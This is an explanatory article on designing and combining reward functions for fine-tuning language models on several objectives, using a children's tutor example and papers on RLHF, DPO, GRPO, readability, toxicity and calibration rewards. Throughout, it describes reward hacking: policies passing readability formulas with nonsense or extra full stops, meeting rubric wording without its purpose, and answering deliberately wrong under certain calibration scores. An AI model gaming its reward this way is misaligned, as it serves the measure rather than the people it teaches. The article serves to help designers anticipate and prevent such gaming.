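# Specifying rewards for fine-tuning language models on several objectives

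## What does it mean to fine-tune a language model for several objectives?

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, such as a question, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y. Researchers call the model π a policy in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and adjusts its behavior according to a score. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to make the responses they want more likely.

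Developers usually want a fine-tuned model to meet more than one objective. For example, a tutoring assistant for primary schools should be correct, safe and readable by a ten-year-old. If a child asks why ice floats, an answer about hydrogen bonds and lattice density is correct but too hard for her to understand, while "Cold things are lighter" is readable but wrong. A short answer explaining that water takes up more room when it freezes is both correct and readable. Fine-tuning aims to make that kind of answer likely across thousands of questions, including some about matches or bleach, where the answer must also be safe.

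A reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and training adjusts the model to raise that number. For the tutor, the primary reward would be for correct answers. Safety and reading level would each get an auxiliary reward, which a developer adds to the primary reward for a further aim.

### Three training routes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people finding it easier to compare two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI first fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network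 of 6 billion parameters that gives each response a score. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, with a difference of 1 corresponding to about 73%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. However, the scores are only estimates of people's preferences, and people differ. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

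A task with an answer key does not need a reward model, because a program can check the answers. It can compare the tutor's answer to 3/4 + 1/8 with 7/8 and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training with such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward this way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, on two such rewards with equal weight. One was for correct answers and for code that passed its tests, and the other was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a policy scores high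 on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted.

An answer key can check the solution to a fractions problem, but not whether a ten-year-old could follow the explanation. For qualities like this, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, that a person or a model uses to grade each response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubric rewards alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards, and notes that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the grader. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a result in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

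Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a larger step when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

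When DPO is used with several objectives, the people who label the preference pairs set the trade-off between them. For example, a teacher who marks a simple explanation as better than a precise one has chosen simplicity over precision. Unless the developer collects separate pairs for each objective, there is no weight to adjust afterwards.

### The standard objective

Most of the work on several rewards starts from one expression, with small variations. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, set up the problem in a form that works out to this:

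$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts from the training collection and the policy's own responses to them. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes the average weighted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

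| Symbol | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| D | the collection of prompts that training draws on | the designer |
| rᵢ | the i-th reward function; the tutor has three, so N = 3 | the designer |
| wᵢ | the weight, which sets how much a point of reward i counts against a point of the others | the designer |
| β | the price of each unit of movement away from the starting model | the designer |
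| π_ref | the starting (reference) model | usually the model after imitation training |
| KL | the size of the movement: zero if nothing has changed, large if the policy now favours responses that the starting model rarely gave | training computes it |
| π | the policy | the result of training |

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy produces very different text. Second, without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason has less force when the reward comes from an answer key, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, omits the penalty. DeepSeek kept it for R1-Zero with a small coefficient, β = 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the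 latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement and the total change could keep growing.

What β does is easiest to see in the exact solution of the problem, which Rafailov and colleagues use. Write r for the whole weighted sum of rewards. The best policy is then

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

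where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting tutor is equally likely to give either of two explanations of ice, and one of them has a total reward 1 point higher. With β = 1 the trained tutor gives the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. The starting probability stays in the formula as a factor, so a response that the starting model would practically never produce needs an enormous reward to become common.

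DPO comes from solving the same formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) cancels in that difference. This leaves an expression containing only the policy and the starting model, which a developer can fit directly to the preference pairs.

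The training prompts are as much a part of the specification as the reward weights, although they get less attention. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the reward model for that set scored the response. No weight balanced the two objectives on any single prompt, so the balance had to come from the number of prompts in each set. If a tutor's training prompts never mention bleach, the safety reward gives it no training on that subject, however large the reward's weight.

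### Group-relative policy optimisation

The objective doesn't specify how to find the best policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. A response's advantage is how much better it scored than this baseline, and it sets the size of the update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it replaces the second network's estimate with the mean score of several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts this mean from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage of every token in that response. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

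Suppose the tutor produces four responses to a question about fractions, and each of its three rewards, for safety, correctness and readability, is either 1 or 0 and has a weight of 1. All four responses are safe. One is also correct and readable (total 3), one is correct but too hard (2), one is readable but wrong (2), and one is wrong and too hard (1). The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The correct answer that is too hard and the readable answer that is wrong get the same advantage, which a teacher would not accept. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the totals become 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four responses had the same total, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing beyond the KL term.

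GRPO compares each sample's score with the scores of other samples for the same prompt, so it usually needs many samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and R1-Zero used 16. In the exact objective, doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so only the ratios between the weights matter. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists two methods, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, that subtract the mean but skip this division.

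### From one reward to many

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2020 researchers were using it to train models that summarise text. InstructGPT extended it to a general assistant in 2022, still with a single learned score to represent everything the contractors cared about. Researchers also used GRPO at first mainly to raise one reward, typically for accuracy. R1-Zero had two rewards in January 2025. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to a single language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and then learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. A year later, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA described adding up several rewards and running GRPO on the total as the default practice. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that look up sources and write reports, is typical of current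 work. It gives the largest weight to a rubric reward and adds auxiliary rewards for format, citations and use of the search tools. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics, grading models and programmed checks.

### What "best" means with more than one objective

With one reward, the best policy is the one that scores highest, but with several there is in general no policy that scores highest on all of them (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*). For example, a developer might have three models trained to tutor children. Model A answers 90% of test questions correctly, and children can follow 40% of its answers. Model B scores 80% and 70% on these two measures, and model C scores 75% and 60%. B is better than C on both, so there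 is no reason to pick C. B is 10 points lower than A on correctness but 30 points higher on readability, so the scores alone don't determine which of the two is better. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

The weights determine which point on the front is chosen. If the two weights add up to 1, A wins when the weight on correctness is above 0.75, B wins when it is below that, and C never wins. A weighted sum is one kind of scalarisation, meaning any rule that turns several rewards into one number. Other rules can produce a different winner. Training is also more complicated than choosing among finished models. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, warn that performance does not change in proportion to the weights, and that a new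 set of preferences requires training again from scratch.

### Deciding, measuring and trading

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes a central difficulty of this kind of training as "what you reward and how much". This leaves out an earlier step, which is deciding what the tutor should do. Somebody then has to find a way to measure that and decide how much of one aim to give up for another. Papers on training methods tend to take most of these decisions as given. Ghari and colleagues, for example, assume that the weights are known.

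Deciding what the tutor should do is harder than the word "readable" suggests. Its designers must decide whether it may say "denominator" if it explains the term, and whether a child who asks about bleach should get a chemistry answer, a warning, or advice to ask an adult. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they saw that these aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. They had labellers put helpfulness first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they cared most about those. They acknowledged that the reward therefore didn't follow their own priorities, and explained that building those priorities into training would have needed design decisions that they left for later.

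To measure an aim, designers replace it with a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what they want. OpenAI's team could not compare a model's output with its beliefs to see whether it was honest, so they measured whether its statements were true. They first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but this took too much guessing about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. A rubric is still a proxy, though a more detailed one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training fits the policy to pass the rubric as the training-time grader applies it, without taking into account the aim behind the rubric.

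The weights express the trade-offs between objectives. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its model for keeping to one language, measured by the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the target language. In a comparison run, this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

People confuse the three tasks because failures in any of them can look the same from outside. Suppose the finished tutor talks to ten-year-olds as if they were four. The team may never have decided whether technical terms were allowed, in which case it needs a teacher's answer before it changes the training code. Or the readability formula may count syllables and mark down every biology answer that contains "photosynthesis", in which case the team needs to discard the formula. In either case, lowering the weight on reading level would reduce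 the problem without fixing its cause, and the tutor would lose some real readability. Changing the weight is the right fix only when the aim and the measure are already sound.

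## How is an auxiliary reward built, and what makes it hard?

Developers write auxiliary rewards mostly because their preference data lacks what they want or favors the opposite. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) trained a chatbot at Pinterest that was meant to be safe and readable for older primary and middle-school pupils, using three public collections of rated conversations. In their May 2025 revision, which renames the method Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), they report that under 5% of the training responses were unsafe, so the data held few examples of what to avoid. Readability was the worse problem. 54.1% of the preferred responses were less readable than the rejected ones, so a model trained on these preferences alone would learn, on balance, to write harder text.

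The 2024 experiments, on five models of 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, suggest that this is what happened. After imitation training, an average of 25% of responses were above a ninth-grade reading level (age 14 to 15). The average was 31% after further training with DPO and 35% after further training with KTO, a related method that learns from responses labelled good or bad. A split of 54 to 46 is small, so part of the rise may have another cause. On the Pythia models, for example, both methods produced rambling answers, about half of them more than five times as long as the preferred response. But the increase under KTO was just as large on the two Llama models, where the paper reports no such rambling.

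Individual examples can be worse than the averages. For one prompt that asked for the worst profane words, raters preferred a response that opened by declaring hatred for human stupidity.

Badrinath and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding rewards. To recover an exact ranking of all n possible responses to a prompt from pairwise comparisons, a developer would need on the order of n log n comparisons, and n is astronomically large. A reward function can represent any such ranking. This argument is weak because models generalise from the pairs they see and nobody needs an exact ranking. The practical argument is stronger, because a function that computes reading level takes very little compute to run on any response, while teaching reading level through preferences requires a new round of labelling.

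### Four ways to build the reward

The easiest auxiliary reward to build is a program check, which needs only a rule that can be written as code, such as a word limit or a required layout. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one to make a model give its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. A response passed only if it contained all the required tags in the right order, but the check could not test the content of the analysis. The trained models followed the layout almost perfectly. On mathematics problems, however, their uncertainty analyses stayed generic and were often unrelated to particular steps of the solution.

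To close that gap, Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write proper analyses of 500 problems and fine-tuned the model on them before reinforcement learning. Calibration improved, but accuracy on question sets outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra step.

Length seems even easier to check, but rewarding brevity can favor unhelpful answers. UPO's optional length reward is max((T − length)/T, 0), where T is the longest text the model can handle. An empty response therefore gets the highest score, and "No" scores nearly as well, whatever the question. Badrinath and colleagues point out that "No" is a bad answer to a question that needs lengthy reflection, so they evaluated length relative to the preferred response, but they kept absolute length in the training reward. A tutor trained hard on that reward could score well without explaining anything.

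Even mathematical answers can be hard to check automatically, because a program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Damani and colleagues found that such errors were frequent enough to destabilise training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. This made checking nearly perfect but narrowed the training set to problems the program could handle.

The next easiest option is an off-the-shelf classifier, a model that somebody else has already trained to recognise a quality, so the developer needs no labels. To measure safety, Badrinath and colleagues used toxic-bert, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. However, the developer has to accept somebody else's definition of that quality. If a child asks the tutor about bleach and gets a polite recipe for a poisonous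 gas, none of the six categories applies and the response scores as safe.

A policy can also satisfy a toxicity classifier by saying less. In one 2024 comparison on Llama-13B, the researchers dropped the preference objective and trained by reinforcement learning alone, adding a reward of 1 for preferred responses and 0 for rejected ones to the auxiliary rewards. The classifier rated the model's answer worse than the preferred one in 5.8% of safety comparisons, down from 10.5%, and 12.5% of responses were above a ninth-grade reading level, down from 24.4%. But GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured the model's answer over the preferred one only 30.6% of the time, down from 44.4%. The researchers attribute the better safety and readability largely to less helpful answers.

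In the same comparison, a run of a rival method, MODPO, seemed to diverge, and the model began to write only in German. Its GPT-4 score was zero, but its safety figure was 11.1%, about the same as the working model's 10.5%. The safety figure alone would not have revealed the failure.

When no ready-made classifier fits, a developer can train a reward model for one attribute. As with InstructGPT's reward model, people compare responses, but they judge a single quality, such as whether a ten-year-old could follow the response. The labels cost money, but they let the developer define the attribute to suit the project. MODPO's original experiments used reward models trained on expert annotations from the dataset in question. Badrinath and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why MODPO did so much better there than in their own tests, which used generic measures that were easy to obtain.

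A reward model trained to score one attribute may learn a shortcut in the labels instead of the attribute itself. If most of the readable answers in the training pairs happen to be short, or to begin with a friendly question, the model may learn to score shortness or friendliness. Training against that score can then push the policy to write answers that are shorter or friendlier than any the labellers saw.

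Grading by rubric avoids collecting a large set of labels. The tutor's criteria might include "explains every technical term" and "uses an example a child would know". A rubric can cover qualities that no formula captures, but every training response requires a call to the grader, and the grader doesn't score qualities the rubric leaves out. The policy can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, for instance by ending every answer with "for example, think of a pizza". Writing good criteria for subjects such as medicine or law usually takes an expert.

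Model graders have biases that the developer has to account for. Badrinath and colleagues shuffled the order of the two responses before showing them to GPT-4, because its verdict can depend on which comes first. Damani and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to mark short factual answers and withheld the reasoning behind each answer, since reading it could bias the verdict. Both teams used these graders for evaluation. The same biases would do more damage in training, because a policy that scores higher when it explains a wrong answer persuasively will learn to write persuasive explanations.

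### The reading-level reward, worked through

UPO's reward for reading level takes one line:

$$r_{\text{read}} = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{9 - \text{grade}}{5},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

A response at US grade 4 (age 9 to 10) gets 1, and one at grade 6.5 gets 0.5. Responses at grades 9 and 12 both get 0.

Giving 0 to everything above grade 9 is a problem for training. Suppose the tutor writes four explanations of photosynthesis, at grades 10, 11, 12 and 14. The grade 10 version is easier to read than the grade 14 version, but all four get 0, so under GRPO readability contributes nothing to their advantages. If the starting model nearly always writes above grade 9 on some topic, the reward provides almost no training signal on that topic. A longer slope, such as (16 − grade)/12, would give 0.5 at grade 10 and 0.17 at grade 14. It would also reward text that is too hard for ten-year-olds,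 which may be why a designer would prefer the cutoff.

The formula also doesn't quite match the stated aim. Badrinath and colleagues describe a target between the 4th and 9th grades, but a response at grade 8.9 gets a reward of only 0.02. Within the target range, simpler text always gets a higher reward. There is also no lower limit, so a response at grade 1 gets the full reward, which gives the tutor an incentive to write at a six-year-old's level for ten-year-old students.

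UPO takes the grade itself from text_standard, a function in a free Python package. PyPI's *Textstat* documentation describes the function as a consensus of the package's readability formulas, and lists eight of them. Most combine sentence length with a measure of word difficulty. Flesch–Kincaid counts syllables per word, and Dale–Chall looks words up in a list of the 3,000 most common. Coleman–Liau uses characters per word instead of syllables, according to the source code of textacy, another text-analysis library. Few chatbot answers have as many as 30 sentences, and the Textstat documentation warns that SMOG, another of the eight formulas, is statistically invalid for texts shorter than that.

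None of these counts depends on whether the text is true, or even on whether it makes sense. Flesch–Kincaid is the easiest to work by hand:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"Plants make food by photosynthesis" has five words and nine syllables, so its grade is 7.6 and its reward is 0.28. "Plants make food by magic" has six syllables, so its grade is 0.5 and its reward is 1. UPO's consensus would give somewhat different numbers, but it is also computed from counts of this kind.

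The policy can also raise the reward by changing only the punctuation. A 24-word sentence that averages 1.5 syllables per word scores at grade 11.5 and gets a reward of 0. Splitting it into three eight-word sentences lowers the grade to 5.2 and raises the reward to 0.75. Shorter sentences often help children, which is why the formulas include sentence length, but adding two full stops doesn't make a hard explanation easy.

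### Two versions of the safety reward

The toxicity classifier returns six probabilities, one for each category, and the designer has to turn them into one number. The paper does this differently in its two versions. Write rᵢ for the probability of category i:

$$\text{2024:}\;\; \max_i\,(1 - r_i) \qquad\qquad \text{2025:}\;\; 1 - \max_i r_i$$

The 2024 and 2025 formulas look almost identical but can give very different rewards. The 2025 formula subtracts the highest category probability from 1, so a response with a probability of 0.9 for toxicity and 0.01 for each of the other five categories gets a reward of 0.10. The 2024 formula subtracts the lowest probability, so the same response gets 0.99. As printed in 2024, the reward is low only for a response that is toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit and an identity attack all at once.

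This may be only a typesetting error, but the code that computed the safety reward is unpublished, and the training code in the 2025 appendix takes precomputed rewards as input. The 2024 results don't settle the question either. On the most toxic 5% of prompts (about 26), the method produced fewer unsafe responses than plain KTO for four of the five models, but the margins of error overlapped for all five. Either a safety reward that hardly varied or a working one tested on so few prompts would produce results like these.

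Either way, the example shows how easy it is to get a reward wrong. Training with the 2024 formula would run without errors, and the average safety reward would look excellent from the first step, because nearly every response would score close to 1. A designer can catch a mistake like this by scoring a few responses by hand before training, including at least one that should score badly.

### What UPO did with its rewards

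UPO scores the responses already in the dataset, whereas PPO and GRPO score new responses that the policy generates during training. A small network attached to the language model predicts the total auxiliary reward for each prompt, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. Training then raises the probability of each response in proportion to exp(λ × advantage). With λ = 5, the setting used for the main 2024 results, a response that scores 0.2 above the prediction counts 2.7 times as much as one that matches it. UPO adds this term to an ordinary preference objective, usually KTO.

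UPO is designed this way to save computing time. Badrinath and colleagues estimate that generating fresh responses from Llama-13B for 15,000 training steps would take about 26 days on eight A100 processors, whereas UPO needs about one. The design probably also makes gaming harder, since the reward never scores text the policy generates. The policy can't be rewarded for an empty response unless the data contains empty responses. UPO is therefore a fairly easy test of its reward functions, which could behave worse under GRPO.

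The team gave safety a weight of 0.95 and readability a weight of 0.05, so going from grade 9 to grade 4 changes the reward by only 0.05. They based these weights on their intuition that toxicity matters more, and did not tune them for the main results. They report that equal weights gave a higher GPT-4 score but worse safety.

The classifier rated UPO's answers less safe than the preferred ones in 2.2% of comparisons, averaged over the five models on the full set of test prompts in the 2025 version. The figure was 3.3% for KTO and 2.7% for the model before preference training. An offline version of PPO that used the same auxiliary rewards had a rate of 2.4%, which is within the margin of error.

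A separate run on Llama-13B added only the readability reward to the preference objective. The average reading level was grade 7.0, compared with 9.2 for KTO, and 40% fewer responses were above ninth grade. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, UPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred ones 47% of the time, against 42% for KTO, so simpler language didn't make the answers noticeably worse by this measure. With DPO as the base instead, the average readability reward rose from 0.29 to 0.43.

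The readability gain was smaller when all the rewards were used together. In the 2024 version, 26% of responses were still above ninth-grade level, averaged over the five models, compared with 35% for KTO and 25% before any preference training. The auxiliary reward had mostly undone the harm to readability from the preference data.

These numbers show that UPO raises the rewards it is given. They are weaker evidence that the model became safer or easier to read, because the experiments used the same toxicity classifier and reading formula for both training and evaluation. Badrinath and colleagues defend reusing the classifier by saying that they wanted to test whether the method optimises its stated objective, and that another safety measure might disagree with the one they trained on. That is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it can't reveal a fault in the reward, because the evaluation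 would have the same fault. GPT-4 provided a separate check on overall quality, but it stood in for human judges, and its prompt covered safety, helpfulness and length but not reading level.

The team argues for such measures largely on practical grounds. Expert labels are rare and expensive, while a Python formula or a small classifier costs little, so they accepted some noise. In the discussion that closes the 2024 version, the team concedes that the weights are hard to set and that it is unclear which kinds of reward suit language models. Much of the earlier work used yes-or-no rewards from human labels, and a continuous score from a classifier may behave differently.

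### A reward that provably does its job

A designer can have some assurance that a reward for calibration will work. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise works against this. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of, and a wrong answer earns the same as admitting ignorance. The model therefore does best by always guessing, and gains nothing by saying that it is guessing.

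Damani and colleagues add one term to the usual reward. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model states. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade probability forecasts. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

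There is an obvious worry about this reward. The easiest way to be perfectly calibrated is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues warn that this can happen in earlier methods that trained on calibration alone. A short calculation shows why it doesn't pay here. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then

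$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[-q^2\right] \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last form shows that, whatever the answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, because any other confidence subtracts something, so the best strategy is to report confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct.

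For the tutor's sum of 3/4 + 1/8, suppose the model assigns 7/8 an 80% chance of being right and 4/12 a 10% chance. Answering 7/8 with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.64 on average. Answering 4/12 with a confidence of 0.1 earns 0.01, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. The likeliest answer with calibrated confidence earns the most, so the policy never has to choose between accuracy and calibration.

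Small changes to the reward break this. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, also rewards honest confidence. It adds ln q to the reward when the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. The table assumes honest confidence and gives the best expected reward for an answer with a given chance of being right.

| Chance the answer is right | Correctness − squared error | Correctness + logarithmic score | Correctness − 2 × squared error | Squared error alone |
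|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence in it. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. Any attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success earns less on average than a deliberate mistake, so the best policy on hard questions is to give an answer known to be wrong and report zero confidence in it.

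Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding rewards that favor deliberate errors. If a correct answer earns λ points, the penalty for stating confidence p when the answer is right must never exceed the penalty when it is wrong by more than λ. For the squared error, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. Raising λ to 3 helps, but the model still scores higher by deliberately answering wrong on questions where it has less than about a 13% chance of being right.

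The condition also limits how much weight a designer can give calibration. If the squared error counts double, as in the fourth column of the table, an honest attempt with a 25% chance of success earns less than a deliberate error. A designer who cared a lot about calibration might well choose that weight, and would have no reason to expect it to cause wrong answers.

### How the calibration reward performed

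Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

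| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the calibration term left accuracy on HotpotQA about the same, as the theory predicts, and reduced calibration error to nearly zero. On other datasets, ordinary training worsened calibration, while the combined reward halved the initial calibration error. In a second experiment, with training on 15,000 mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7% with the calibration term and 72.9% without it, and calibration error was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it.

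Some of the improvement could have come from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers gave the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, its HotpotQA calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, still far below both. So most of the gain came from the reward. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, came close to the combined reward on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but did worse on the other datasets (0.24) and requires running two large models.

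The proof covers only the best possible policy on the training questions, not how close training gets to that policy or how the model behaves on other questions. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers. The proof also defines a correct answer as one the checker accepts. HotpotQA training used exact string matching, so the reward encourages the model to report low confidence in a right answer if its wording doesn't match the reference.

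The calibration reward was provable because a checker could compare each stated confidence with an outcome. The tutor's reading-level reward has no such outcome unless somebody tests whether children understood the answer. A developer could ask a sample of ten-year-olds to explain the answers back and check how well the reading-level formula predicts the results. That wouldn't be a proof, but it would expose answers like "Plants make food by magic", which use simple words but explain nothing.

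## How are several rewards combined into one training signal?

PPO and GRPO both need a single score for each response, so a developer with separate scores for correctness and readability has to choose a rule that turns two numbers into one. Suppose the tutor can give three answers to a question, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1:

| Response | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A: a textbook paragraph that no ten-year-old could follow | 1 | 0 |
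| B: a simple answer that is wrong | 0 | 1 |
| C: an answer with a gap in it and some hard words | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Of the three answers, C is probably the only one that would teach a child anything, though it isn't a good answer. Whether training favors it depends on the rule for combining the rewards.

### Weighted sums

The usual rule is the weighted sum from the standard objective, which for two rewards is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. If the weights add up to 1 and correctness has weight w, then A gets a combined reward of w, B gets 1 − w and C gets 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights puts C first.

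A weighted sum suits a designer who would trade correctness for readability at the same rate however good or bad the response is. A fixed rate probably doesn't suit the tutor, because making a wrong answer easier to read is worth very little. It is more reasonable for small matters such as layout. *MR. Judge* (2025), for example, trains a model to pick the best response and put its reasoning between the right tags. It weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, so a right choice with broken tags still scores far above a wrong one with perfect tags.

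Designers can also weight rewards through their sizes, without explicit coefficients. *GuardianBench* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether an instruction to a robot is safe, adds three rewards. The label scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The layout scores 0.1 if it is the required one and −1 otherwise. A response under 20 or over 400 tokens loses 1. At an allowed length, a correct label in the wrong layout therefore totals 0, while a wrong label in the right layout totals 0.1. A correct label in the right layout also totals 0.1 if the response is too short or too long. This may do no harm if the model learns the layout quickly, but a reader who saw only the 0.1 for layout would expect correctness to dominate.

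*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) explains its choice of weight. It trains agents that search for information, and adds 0.25 times a retrieval-progress score to the final-answer score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a fully right answer always outranks a fully wrong one. Partly right answers can still be ranked in the wrong order. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with full retrieval credit totals 0.85 and beats one that scores 0.8 with no retrieval credit. To see how often a bonus would reverse rankings like this, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved search attempts before training. This check takes little compute and works for any weighted sum.

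### Weights also set how far the model moves

With a KL penalty, lower-reward responses keep some probability after training. The exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting tutor is equally likely to give A, B and C, both weights are 0.5, and β is 0.1. The factors are e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴·⁵, or about 148, 148 and 90, so the trained tutor gives A and B about 38% of the time each and C about 23%.

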